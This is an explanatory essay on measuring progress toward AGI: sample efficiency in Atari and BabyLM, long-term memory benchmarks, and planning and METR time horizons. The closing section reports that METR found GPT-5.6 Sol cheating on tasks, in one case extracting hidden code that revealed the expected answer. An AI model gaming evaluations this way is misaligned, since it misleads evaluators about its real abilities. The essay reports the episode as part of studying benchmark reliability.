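
| Game | Random play | Human | EfficientZero | Share of human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 414.1 | 1,432% |
| Q*bert | 163.9 | 13,455.0 | 13,781.9 | 102% |
| Frostbite | 65.2 | 4,334.7 | 296.3 | 5% |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 96.7 | 0.1% |

Without Breakout, EfficientZero's mean human-normalized score would drop from 194% to about 145%. EfficientZero beat the human score in 14 of the 26 games, but not in Frostbite, the game used to make the original point.

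*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) notes that the human scores come from the DQN work and belong to professional players. Professionals set a high standard, but their scores measure how well they played after two hours of practice, not how quickly they reached that level. If a person can reach the reference score on Frostbite in 15 minutes, a machine that takes two hours still scores 100%, despite needing eight times as much play.

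Later systems have made less progress than the headline result of 2021 might suggest. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) compares six systems that learn a model of the game. All have means above 120%, but their medians range from 37% to 71%. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox prefer the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all runs and so excludes extreme results like those on Breakout. Their system averages the outputs of five networks and scored 96% by this measure, against 84% for a single network of the same design. It also needed eight times as much computing, which a count of hours played doesn't include.

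The choice of games probably also makes the machines look more capable than they are. Feigenbaum and colleagues say the 26 games don't require advanced exploration or memory. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) found 29 other Atari games significantly harder, and reported that no system had reached human level on all 26 without using far more than two hours of play. Even a good score may depend on strategies that fail when the game changes slightly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested trained systems on altered Atari games and found that some did much worse after changes that should have made the game easier, such as stopping all the traffic in a game about crossing a road.

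Results on Atari 100k showed that neural networks don't always need hundreds of hours to learn what a person learns in two. They didn't show whether a single system could learn this quickly across many kinds of task, because EfficientZero trains a new network for every game.

### A child's words and a model's

The gap in language looks much larger. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, say that pretraining, a language model's initial training on text, typically involves trillions of words. For children, they cite the limits of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to build language models from a "developmentally realistic" number of words. The main track allows 100 million words and a smaller one allows 10 million. These limits are contest rules and don't measure what particular children have heard. But if the larger one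 is a rough guide, each trillion words of pretraining is 10,000 times what a child hears.

This ratio exaggerates the difference in efficiency, because the two learners don't end up with the same skills. A child learns to speak a language, while the model also learns law, chemistry and several programming languages. Chollet compares efficiency only at a fixed level of skill, which rules out this kind of comparison.

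BabyLM comes closer to a fair test by limiting the number of words a model is trained on and testing a narrower skill, mainly grammar. Since 2023, entrants have trained small models and tested them on minimal pairs, pairs of sentences that differ in a single grammatical feature, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

Bazin and colleagues reviewed winning entries from the first three editions, along with related studies. They found that models trained on realistic amounts of data generally did worse than people on tests of grammar. Making the data more like a child's had mixed effects. For example, putting simple sentences before complex ones did not reliably help. Ordering the data based on the model's own predictions had a substantial effect, though children may not learn in a similar way.

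The models also had some help that children don't get. The first two editions let them read the data any number of times, and the next two set a limit of ten. A model that reads 100 million words ten times processes a billion, while a child hears each sentence once. The organisers defended repetition by saying that people can learn again from their memories, but Bazin and colleagues say the organisers gave no justification for this. The text wasn't always very childlike either. Speech directed at children made up only about 10% of the training data of the second edition's winner.

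Children, however, hear words while people point at things, look at them and react to what the child does. A model trained only on text gets none of this. BabyLM's results suggest that current methods can't learn a child's command of grammar from the number of words a child hears, but they can't show how much of the shortfall comes from the learning method and how much from the missing sights, sounds and social interaction.

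### Where the count should start

Language models need vastly more experience than people if we count pretraining, but some now match people if we count only from the first move of a new task. Astra, for example, matched people on most levels of ARC-AGI-3 when it had the Provider Adapter.

Any rule for counting experience has to apply to people as well. An adult who sits down to play Breakout has spent decades watching objects move and bounce, while EfficientZero has had only two hours of Breakout. If we count each learner's lifetime experience, EfficientZero is far more efficient than any adult at 14 Atari games. Yet nobody would call it ahead of people on the way to AGI, because it can only play the game it trained on. So sample efficiency matters for AGI only when it holds over a wide range of tasks.

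As a compromise, Chollet's formula suggests counting prior knowledge against a system only so far as it is relevant to the task. A trillion words about law and cooking would then count little against a model solving an abstract puzzle. But we can't measure how much of a model's knowledge is relevant, so Chollet wants tests that rely only on knowledge people have from birth or soon after. His list covers objects, physics and goal-seeking agents, which the ARC-AGI-3 games also rely on, as well as small numbers and basic geometry. If the tasks really are unfamiliar, a model can know much more than this without gaining much advantage.

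Defenders of the models also reply that evolution pretrained people. They argue that a newborn's brain is the product of billions of years of trial and error, so counting a person's experience only from birth is as wrong as counting a model's only after pretraining.

Chollet answers that evolution passes on very little information. Evolution can only encode in DNA what affects survival and stays true for a very long time, and most of that knowledge is ancient and shared with other primates. A rough calculation supports him. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each holding at most two bits, so it can store at most about 750 megabytes. A trillion words of English take up about 6 terabytes, 8,000 times as much.

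But a small amount of information can be extremely valuable, and evolution probably gave people an excellent method of learning that takes up little space. Chollet separates inherited knowledge about the world, which a fair test should control for, from inherited ways of learning, which he says "*are* intelligence". If evolution gave people a better way to learn, that explains why they need less experience, but it doesn't help the defenders of the models, because it gives us no reason to ignore the difference.

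Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs SSI, uses a similar argument. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* of November 2025, he said that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this "super obvious". He accepts that evolution may explain why people are so good at seeing and moving. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because their vision was already good enough by age five. But our ancestors did no programming and hardly any mathematics. He thinks that if people also learn these subjects quickly and reliably, they must have a better general method of learning.

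Programming is the better of his two examples, since Chollet's list of innate knowledge includes numbers and geometry. Neither subject tests only the individual's ability to learn, because students rely on textbooks and teaching methods that other people improved over generations. Sutskever offered no measurements, and said that circumstances made it hard to discuss in detail the principle he thinks is missing. His company is betting that this principle exists, so he has a reason to stress the gap. The ARC-AGI-3 results of September 2026 are evidence against the broadest form of his claim, at least for short games with fixed rules.

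### Giving people and models the same examples

Experiments that give people and AI systems the same material avoid some of these arguments because they hold the amount of new experience equal, though they don't control for earlier knowledge.

*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) tested people and a GPT model on the number game, in which players see one or more numbers that fit a hidden concept and judge which other numbers fit. After seeing only 16, a person might guess even numbers, powers of two or numbers close to 16. People generalised in this way from a single example, while the GPT model rarely went beyond the number it had seen and needed several examples to behave similarly. The study measured how closely each player's answers matched those of a statistical model of ideal guessing, and people's answers matched more closely than the GPT model's. One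 example doesn't determine a correct answer, though, so the GPT model may have been more cautious rather than worse at learning.

Models did better in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026). Fifty people played a graphical game for an hour, with the number of rounds varying, and the models played a text version with the same instructions. Models with extended reasoning matched or beat people at drawing conclusions from the evidence, but did worse than people at gathering it. Models showed the same weakness in the early ARC-AGI-3 results.

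*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) let people and language models choose which recipes to practise in an imaginary alchemy laboratory. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B scored higher on average than people during practice. But most models did worse than people on the tests afterwards, where people averaged 0.64 on material similar to what they had practised and only 0.15 on different material. A high score during practice can therefore overstate how much a learner has learned.

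Prior knowledge also affected the alchemy results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly on the main task but substantially better on a version with the same structure and more meaningful content. If familiar words can change how fast a model appears to learn this much, a single version of a task is a poor basis for comparing models with people.

A fourth experiment tested learning from instruction. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026), an AI agent and people watched tutorials and took the same closed-book test. People often needed only one good video, and the agent remained less accurate. The human comparison was very small, and the researchers say it isn't representative.

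These four studies fit a narrower version of Sutskever's claim. Within a short session, the models of 2025 often learned as well as people when they had clear evidence and time to reason, but they did worse when they had to choose their own evidence or later apply what they had learned. None of the studies includes results for Astra or the other models that did well on ARC-AGI-3, so the gap may have narrowed since.

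### A measurement that would be convincing

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, includes a milestone close to what we need. After less than ten minutes of playing a randomly selected computer game, a system must play it about as well as a human novice. This sets a skill level and limits practice to a human-sized amount. Choosing the game at random also keeps developers from preparing for that specific game, although a model may have read detailed guides to almost any published game.

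The most convincing version would use several kinds of new task, such as games, an invented language, unfamiliar simulated equipment or made-up office procedures. Testers would write the tasks after the developer had finished the model. The model and people with no special background would get the same instructions and have the same actions available, and testers would count how many examples or attempts each needed to reach a fixed level of skill. The model would meet the milestone if, without retraining by its developer, it needed no more experience than the typical person on nearly every kind of task.

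The comparison should count only the experience that a person or system gets after starting a new task. An adult brings a lifetime of general knowledge to the task and a model brings its pretraining, but if the task is newly invented, little of either will be directly relevant. Someone who thinks pretraining should count could still ask for the BabyLM comparison, in which a model learns from only as much data as a child gets. Success there would be a major discovery about learning, but an AGI wouldn't have to learn that way. It would have to handle situations that its training text never covered, such as working for a new employer or dealing with a new disease.

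Testers would also need to give each learner a second version of every task, with some details changed and no further practice, because the alchemy experiment shows that good scores during practice may not last. And they would have to include the people and model runs that never reached the required level. Suppose a model learns a task in 20 attempts on three runs out of ten and fails on the other seven, while nine people out of ten learn it in 40. The median number of attempts among the successes alone would make the model look twice as efficient as the people.

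## What would count as memory that lasts and is used in reasoning?

An assistant that learns a company's filing rules in 20 attempts has gained little if it needs the same 20 attempts the next morning. GPT-4 and GPT-5 had this problem when Hendrycks and colleagues assessed them, and both scored zero for storing long-term memories. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) considered long-term memory storage the most uncertain remaining gap between AI and AGI, and the only one that would need a breakthrough.

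Companies have since given their agents ways to keep information between sessions. According to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork can both save memories and reusable procedures. An agent that does this can often repeat what a user said last week, but it's less clear whether it does better work as a result.

### Where a system can keep what it learns

The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time. Developers measure its length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model can draw on anything a user types or any document the software running the model inserts, but it may overlook a relevant passage in a long text. When the session ends or the window fills up, the information is lost unless the software has saved it elsewhere.

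External notes are files or database entries outside the model. The model or its harness writes them, and a later search copies the relevant ones back into the context window. Notes can last for years and hold far more than the window. But a note has no effect if nothing prompts the system to look for it. It may also be out of date, or leave out a detail that later matters, as Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games apparently did.

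A model can also keep information, such as its knowledge of French, in its weights, which change through further training. The model doesn't have to look this information up, because the weights affect everything it writes. But training on new material can damage older abilities, and it's hard to find and correct a single outdated fact among billions of numbers. Khoja and Hiscott describe the models of 2025 as "frozen" after training, so using them didn't change their weights.

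*Continual Learning Exam* uses one formula for both kinds of lasting change:

(new weights, new notes) = update(old weights, old notes, experience)

If the weights are frozen, all of the learning has to go into the notes.

### Using a memory without a reminder

A system reaches this milestone if it can identify relevant information from an earlier session without a reminder and use it to reason about a new problem. If any of that information has changed, the system must use the current version.

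Suppose an AI system works for a small museum. In March, it deals with a failed delivery and learns that the museum's loading door is 1.8 metres wide. In April, it files a builder's invoice that lists the door's new width as 2.4 metres. In June, the curator asks which of two sculptures to borrow for the autumn exhibition, without mentioning the door. One comes in a crate that measures 2.1 metres on its narrowest side. The other is cheaper to insure, but the narrowest side of its crate is 2.6 metres.

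If the system doesn't consider the door, it will recommend the sculpture that is cheaper to borrow, which won't fit through it. If it remembers only the measurement from March, it will reject both sculptures. The right choice is the sculpture in the 2.1-metre crate, which the system can identify only by connecting the curator's question with an invoice it filed two months earlier.

A system that recommended the cheaper sculpture might still say "2.4 metres" if the curator asked how wide the door was. It would therefore get full marks on a quiz about stored facts, even though it failed to use the door's width when recommending a sculpture.

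### Long texts in a single session

The least demanding tests put everything in the context window at once. In GraphWalks, the window contains a large network of points joined by arrows, and each point is named with a random-looking code. Given a starting point, the model has to list every point a certain number of steps away. If the arrows are A→B, A→C, B→D and C→E, the points two steps from A are D and E.

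The arrows can appear in any order, so a reader who meets B→D before A→B doesn't yet know that B matters and has to come back to it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* contrasts GraphWalks with an easier test, in which the model has to find, say, the third poem about tapirs in a long conversation. One careful read-through is enough for that test, but not for GraphWalks.

On networks of 256,000 to 1 million tokens, Google reports scores of 84.2% for Gemini 4 Argon, 71.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. ASCII.jp notes that these are Google's own figures, not an independent comparison. It is also hard to tell from them how well models handle length. Chroma, a company that makes databases for AI, points out that a longer input contains a larger network, which makes the problem itself harder.

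GraphWalks tests whether a model can combine pieces of information that are far apart, which it would have to do to use a long set of notes. But the model is told exactly what to look for and doesn't have to retain anything after the session, so a model with no lasting memory could score 100%.

### Questions about earlier sessions

LongMemEval has 500 questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant, in histories of about 115,000 tokens or more. Some questions require information from a single session, others from several. The rest cover the order of events, facts that have changed, and things the user never said, where the assistant should decline to answer. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) considers the questions about timing and changed facts the most revealing, because the system has to distinguish an old value from its correction.

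The models of 2025 were much worse at combining information from several sessions than at finding one statement. Zep, which sells memory software, found that GPT-4.1 correctly answered 96% of questions about something the assistant had said in a single session, but only 39% of questions that drew on several sessions. o4-mini, a reasoning model, scored 100% and 57%.

A history of 115,000 tokens now fits easily into the window of a leading model, which can read all of it before answering. *Memanto* (2026) cites analyses suggesting that, as windows grow, scores on tests like this depend more on how well the model reasons and less on its memory system. MemoryAgentBench, with 2,071 questions and an average of 285,000 tokens, has the same problem. A benchmark can restore the need for memory by making the history too long to read at once, as BEAM does with histories of up to 10 million tokens.

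*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) went further still, to 115 million tokens, and replaced chats with records of AI agents working on websites such as an online shop and an office help desk. Its 451 questions cover what an experienced colleague would know, including where things are, how the pages change, how to carry out common tasks and which problems recur. Without the records, the best model answered only 14.1% correctly, so general knowledge is little help.

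In the main test, a memory system goes through up to 500 records in order, then receives a question and returns at most 200,000 tokens of evidence. A separate model, the same for every memory system, answers from that evidence. The best conventional search system scored 48.5%. Codex, which could freely search the records as ordinary files, scored 69.3%. Wu and colleagues' version of this approach, which adds instructions and helper programs, scored 72.5%. Codex took about three minutes per question, which would be acceptable for a monthly report but too slow for a conversation.

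Another of their experiments is closer to the museum example. Some questions present a message and screenshot from an inexperienced worker who has run into trouble, and the model has to recognise a problem that agents had met before. Wu and colleagues gave Codex, running the small model GPT-5.4-mini, only the records that contained the answers. It scored 89.7% overall but 51.7% on these questions, so for this model at least, having the right records was often not enough. This was even with a hint that people don't get in real work, which is that the records provided were relevant.

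Two other benchmarks focus on outdated information. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) introduces Memora, in which a correct answer has to combine several sessions while avoiding memories that are no longer valid. MERIT, from *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), gives credit for actions instead of answers. An agent passes if it leaves a simulated world in the right state, which in the hardest tasks depends on acting on the latest value. A system that could state the museum door's new width but still rejected both sculptures would fail such a test.

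### Getting better on the job

*Continual Learning Exam* (CLE) tests whether agents improve through work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks based on their own jobs, each with five assignments that build on one another. In one task, a chip team is using an old version of a processor design. The agent first lists which later bug fixes affect the team's chip. It then diagnoses a faulty counter and adapts a fix to the old design, using its earlier finding that the design lacks a signal the fix needs. Two assignments later, it writes a notice for customers and corrects an earlier draft wherever it doesn't match the measurements.

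Each of the 120 tasks has five assignments, and an agent must pass each one to reach the next. To pass, it must satisfy every item on a checklist that averages 27 items. The model's weights are frozen, but the agent may keep notes throughout all 120 tasks. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the assignments even with feedback and a second try at each one. It finished all five assignments in 28 tasks (23.3%).

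The paper presents these scores as evidence that sustained learning is hard for current agents. But an agent that learned nothing between assignments and had a 75% chance of passing each one would finish all five about 24% of the time, because 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24. Opus 5's results look a lot like that:

| Assignment | Tasks that reached it | Tasks that passed it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 103 | 86% |
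| 2 | 103 | 68 | 66% |
| 3 | 68 | 47 | 69% |
| 4 | 47 | 40 | 85% |
| 5 | 40 | 28 | 70% |

The shares neither rise nor fall steadily. We would expect a steady fall if the agent were losing track of its earlier work. Longer checklists lower the share on later assignments, but only the tasks that suit the agent best get that far, which raises it. These effects could hide a good deal of learning or forgetting.

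The comparison between harnesses has a similar problem. The same six models passed an average of 28.17% of assignments with a harness called Hermes-Agent and 16.75% with another called OpenClaw. But Hermes-Agent was already ahead on the first assignment (63% to 45% on average), before the agent could have learned anything from earlier assignments in the same task. Its lead may therefore come from being better software for office work rather than from retaining lessons better.

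To measure what memory contributes, researchers would have to run the same agent twice, once with its notes and once with its notes erased before every task. The CLE paper describes this comparison but doesn't include it in its main results. Until someone runs it, CLE is good evidence of how much connected professional work an agent can do, but weak evidence of how much it learns from that work.

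### How notes go wrong

Other studies did compare agents with and without memory, with discouraging results. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied agents that condense their experience into general lessons and rewrite those lessons as they gain more. They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without notes and had it build up notes from the correct solutions. After ten rounds of rewriting, it solved only 10 of the 19. It still solved all 19 when it wrote its notes in one go from the full set of solutions. Both sets of notes drew on the same solutions, so the repeated rewriting must have caused the drop.

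Choosing puzzles that a model has already solved exaggerates any later drop, because some of the original successes were lucky. A repeat with 33 puzzles and ten runs gives a better estimate of the effect. Average accuracy was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one round of note-taking and 38.5% after ten rounds. Luck in the selection can't explain the fall from 55.1% to 38.5%, since the model had notes both times.

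Zhang and colleagues found three main causes. The model grouped experiences that had little in common, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, or, when its experience was narrow, wrote rules that fitted only the cases it had seen. In the museum example, the note "crates over 1.8 metres don't fit through the loading door" might become "avoid large sculptures". That version omits the door and the 1.8-metre limit, so the model could no longer use the April invoice to correct it.

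They also tested agents that could inspect, revise and delete their own notes as they wished:

| Model | Without memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Measuring the decline from the highest point on an uneven curve makes it look larger, so it's fairer to compare the final scores with the scores without memory. By that comparison, only Claude Sonnet 5 benefited from its notes.

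A sound lesson can also be applied to the wrong task. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, had agents repair several kinds of faulty code while saving instructions for later. When the agent kept all its notes in one shared set, instructions from one kind of task interfered with others, and on average it did slightly worse than an agent that never updated its notes. When it retrieved only notes from the same kind of task, it scored 0.055 higher than the agent without updates. But this fix makes the milestone harder to reach, because a system that looks only at notes about exhibitions when planning an exhibition will never find the builder's invoice.

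Keeping the original records works surprisingly well. Zhang and colleagues found that agents with raw records were competitive with agents that had condensed lessons. Codex also got its strong results on LongMemEval-V2 by searching the original files. But the records keep growing, and people with years of experience in a job don't reread all their old records before each decision.

Training a model to write better notes may be a more lasting solution. In *From Player to Master* (2026), a model with frozen weights played poker against the same opponent several times. It scored −1.36 without notes and −0.48 when the researchers gave it an accurate description of the opponent's strategy. With notes from a second model trained to write useful ones, it scored 2.03. So the player could do much better without any change to its weights, but it needed advice in a form it could act on.

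### Forgetting in the weights

A model that kept new information in its weights would not need to search for it, but training a neural network on new material can make it lose much of what it learned earlier. Researchers demonstrated this problem, usually called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989.

David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato proposed the standard ways to measure it in 2017. A network learns T tasks in order. Let R(i, j) be its accuracy on task j just after it has finished learning task i, and let b(j) be the accuracy of an untrained network on task j. Backward transfer is the effect of later learning on earlier tasks:

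backward transfer = [(R(T, 1) − R(1, 1)) + … + (R(T, T−1) − R(T−1, T−1))] / (T − 1)

Forward transfer is the benefit that a network gets on a new task before it has trained on it:

forward transfer = [(R(1, 2) − b(2)) + … + (R(T−1, T) − b(T))] / (T − 1)

Suppose a network learns to identify birds and then butterflies, with four possible answers to each question. After training on birds, it scores 90% on birds and 35% on butterflies. An untrained network would score 25% by guessing. After training on butterflies, it scores 60% on birds and 85% on butterflies. Its backward transfer is 60 − 90 = −30 points, which is severe forgetting. Its forward transfer is 35 − 25 = +10 points, because learning about birds helped a little with butterflies.

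A network that never learned the second task would have a perfect backward transfer of zero, so Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also report the final average accuracy, which here is (60 + 85) / 2 = 72.5%. The same measures would work for an agent that learns through notes, with each block of work replacing a round of training. They would measure an agent's learning more fully than CLE's completion rate does.

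Forgetting is still a problem in language models. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, a 2025 paper, Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a small model new facts and then tested it on unrelated general questions. Ordinary training on the new facts cut its score on those questions by 89%. Training only a small set of added weights cut it by 71%. Their method uses a model with a large bank of memory slots and changes only the slots that the new facts activate unusually strongly. The model learned as many new facts this way, but its score fell by only 11%. This is a big improvement, though a system that lost 11% of its general knowledge with each batch of new facts would soon know too little to do a job.

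### Networks that stop learning

Long training can also make a network worse at learning new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In one experiment, published in *Nature* in 2024, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained a network to distinguish between two kinds of object in photographs, then between two others, and so on for thousands of pairs. Its accuracy fell from about 89% on early pairs to 77% by the 2,000th, roughly the same as a much simpler linear model.

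Their remedy, continual backpropagation, trains the network in the usual way but tracks how useful each unit is. It occasionally resets a few of the least useful units to random values, so the network always has spare capacity for learning. With this change, the network kept learning well.

Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports his view that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The photograph experiments don't show this, because they measured how well the network learned each new pair, not whether it still remembered the old ones. The networks were also tiny compared with a commercial language model.

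Some methods update large models while people are using them, but many are not meant to create lasting memory. *AgentStream* (2026) separates methods that adjust the weights for a single problem from those that carry experience from one problem to the next. The 2024 program that adjusted its weights for each ARC puzzle belongs to the first kind. Such an adjustment can raise a score considerably, but it counts toward lasting memory only if the system keeps it and benefits from it later.

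### Do the weights have to change?

Demis Hassabis has named continual learning and memory among the problems researchers still have to solve before AGI, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He also puts AGI at 2028 or 2029, so he doesn't seem to expect solving them to take long. Sutton objects more fundamentally that people would once have found the phrase "continual learning" redundant because "all learning is continual", and he regards the separate training phase of today's models as the oddity.

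In a 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that employees are valuable mainly because they pick up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they work, and that language models don't do this. He compared working with a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions. The next student would not play well at the first attempt, however good the instructions were.

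Some people at the laboratories think weights can stay fixed, including Brockman, who regards the mechanism as a detail. Khoja and Hiscott report that Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said in an August 2025 interview that "models learn within the context" and that companies might train them to do this better. He also suggested updating the weights during a session.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a long context can't replace memory when work lasts for weeks, and the figures from LongMemEval-V2 support this. The benchmark's 500 records would fill a one-million-token context window 115 times, and an office would produce that many records fairly quickly.

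Notes are a better candidate for lasting memory, because they can hold more than the context window and a system can search them. The poker player improved a great deal through notes alone. Patel's saxophone student is a harder case for notes, because written instructions may not capture some skills.

Researchers could settle this by comparing three versions of the same model over several months of unfamiliar work: one that keeps notes, one that also updates its weights, and one that starts each day without notes or weight updates from earlier days. Comparing the first two with the third would show how much of any improvement came from memory. The work would include problems like the museum's loan, where nobody mentions the relevant fact and an old value has since changed. Researchers would also repeat early tasks at the end to check for forgetting.

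If the version with only notes kept improving until it matched both the version that updates its weights and people doing the same job, then lasting learning could happen with fixed weights. If it levelled off while the version that updates its weights kept improving and retained its old skills, that would be strong evidence that lasting learning requires updating the weights.

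## What would count as planning that the system directs itself?

An agent that remembers everything it has done still has to decide what to do next. Suppose the museum's curator gives her AI system a checklist for borrowing a sculpture: tell the insurer, book a van, reserve the loading door. The system only has to carry out that plan. If she instead says that the sculpture has to be in the gallery by 1 October for less than £8,000, the system must work out the steps itself, put them in a workable order and change them if the van breaks down. If she asks it to bring more children into the museum, it also has to choose which goals to pursue, and it might decide to spend the £8,000 on something other than a sculpture.

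People who call agents "autonomous" often don't distinguish between carrying out a plan, finding a plan for a given goal, and choosing the goal. Self-directed planning requires a system to choose subgoals, order the steps and revise them without a person supplying the plan, so carrying out a given plan doesn't count toward this milestone. Models have become very good at finding plans for goals that someone else has specified, but there is much less evidence that they can choose goals well.

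### Finding a plan when the rules are known

*PlanBench* (2022) introduced a benchmark of the same name that tests whether language models can find plans. Its best-known problems come from Blocksworld, a toy world in which a robot hand moves one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it.

Suppose block C is on block A, block B is beside them on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Putting A on B first is a mistake, because the hand would have to take A off again before it could move B. The shortest plan has six actions: unstack C from A, put down C, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, and stack A on B.

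A language model may get this right because it has read many Blocksworld solutions. The "Mystery" version keeps the rules but replaces the words with unrelated ones, so the same plan becomes: feast C from A, succumb C, attack B, overcome B from C, attack A, overcome A from B. The prompt explains the rules in the same odd vocabulary. A program that searches through possible moves does equally well on both versions, because it uses only the rules. If a model's score collapses on the Mystery version, the model was probably relying on familiar words. A small drop would be weaker evidence, since people would also find that version harder to follow.

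Early scores did collapse on the Mystery version of Blocksworld. In September 2024, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* reported that the best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the standard Blocksworld problems, but no ordinary model reached 5% on the Mystery version. An early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 solved 247 of 600 Mystery problems (41%) after seeing one worked example. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each, compared with 82 seconds for o1. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) judged o1 a significant improvement, but found it expensive and unable to guarantee a valid plan. They got that guarantee by pairing o1 with a separate program that checks its plans.

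PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and 16 steps. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tests language models on 360 new problems of eight kinds, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Each problem also has a copy in which random strings replace all the names. The models could not use tools, and a program checked every plan.

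| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning shows that it recognised four of the eight problem types despite the random names. For example, it identified Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, from the structure of the rules. It may have drawn on remembered strategies for those four types. But the random names lowered its score by seven problems both on the types it recognised (from 104 to 97) and on those it didn't (from 141 to 134). Recall of familiar puzzles therefore can't explain most of its success.

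Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the conventional planner, Scorpion Maidu, is less secure. Gemini solved 44 of the 45 problems about making sandwiches for children, while the planner solved 23. Without those problems, the planner would lead by 211 to 201. The planner also had only 30 minutes on a single processor for each problem, and the models used vastly more computing power. Even so, the claim that language models can't plan, which was reasonable in 2023, is now false for problems of this kind.

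In all of these problems, the system receives a complete list of rules, an exact starting position and a definite goal, and every action has the effect the rules describe. But the curator's van might not turn up, and nobody would give her system a list of everything that could happen on the way to the museum. Some models can now work out the rules and the goal for themselves in short games like the ones in ARC-AGI-3, but longer work requires a different kind of test.

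### How METR computes a time horizon

The most widely quoted measure of how much work an agent can do by itself is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second. One of the longer ones, making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

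METR pays experienced professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI agent try each task several times and fits the same kind of S-shaped curve as the Epoch Capabilities Index, but with difficulty measured by how long a task takes people:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

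Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on this original set of tasks, but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two values determine the curve, on which each halving of a task's length multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5. The curve predicts that Opus 4.5 would succeed on about 71% of one-hour tasks and a third of 16-hour tasks.

The agent succeeds at the longer task more often than it would if the task were a chain of independent short ones. A task of 4 hours 49 minutes is as long as about 11 tasks of 27 minutes. If an agent had an independent 80% chance of completing each part, it would finish all 11 about 9% of the time, not 50%. One possible reason is that agents notice and repair their mistakes, which is part of good planning. Another is that a model can do some tasks every time and others never. METR's *Task-Completion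 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

### Readings beyond the scale

In January 2026, METR expanded the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon rose from 289 to 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729, according to METR (2026). METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest. In March, it corrected an error in the curve-fitting. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* records that by October, METR's data file listed Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours at 50% and 49 minutes at 80%. The 80% figure had nearly doubled for the same model.

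Even the larger task set cannot reliably measure the newest models. In May 2026, METR gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a value of "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above that length were unreliable with its tasks. In June, METR (2026) published three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

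| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

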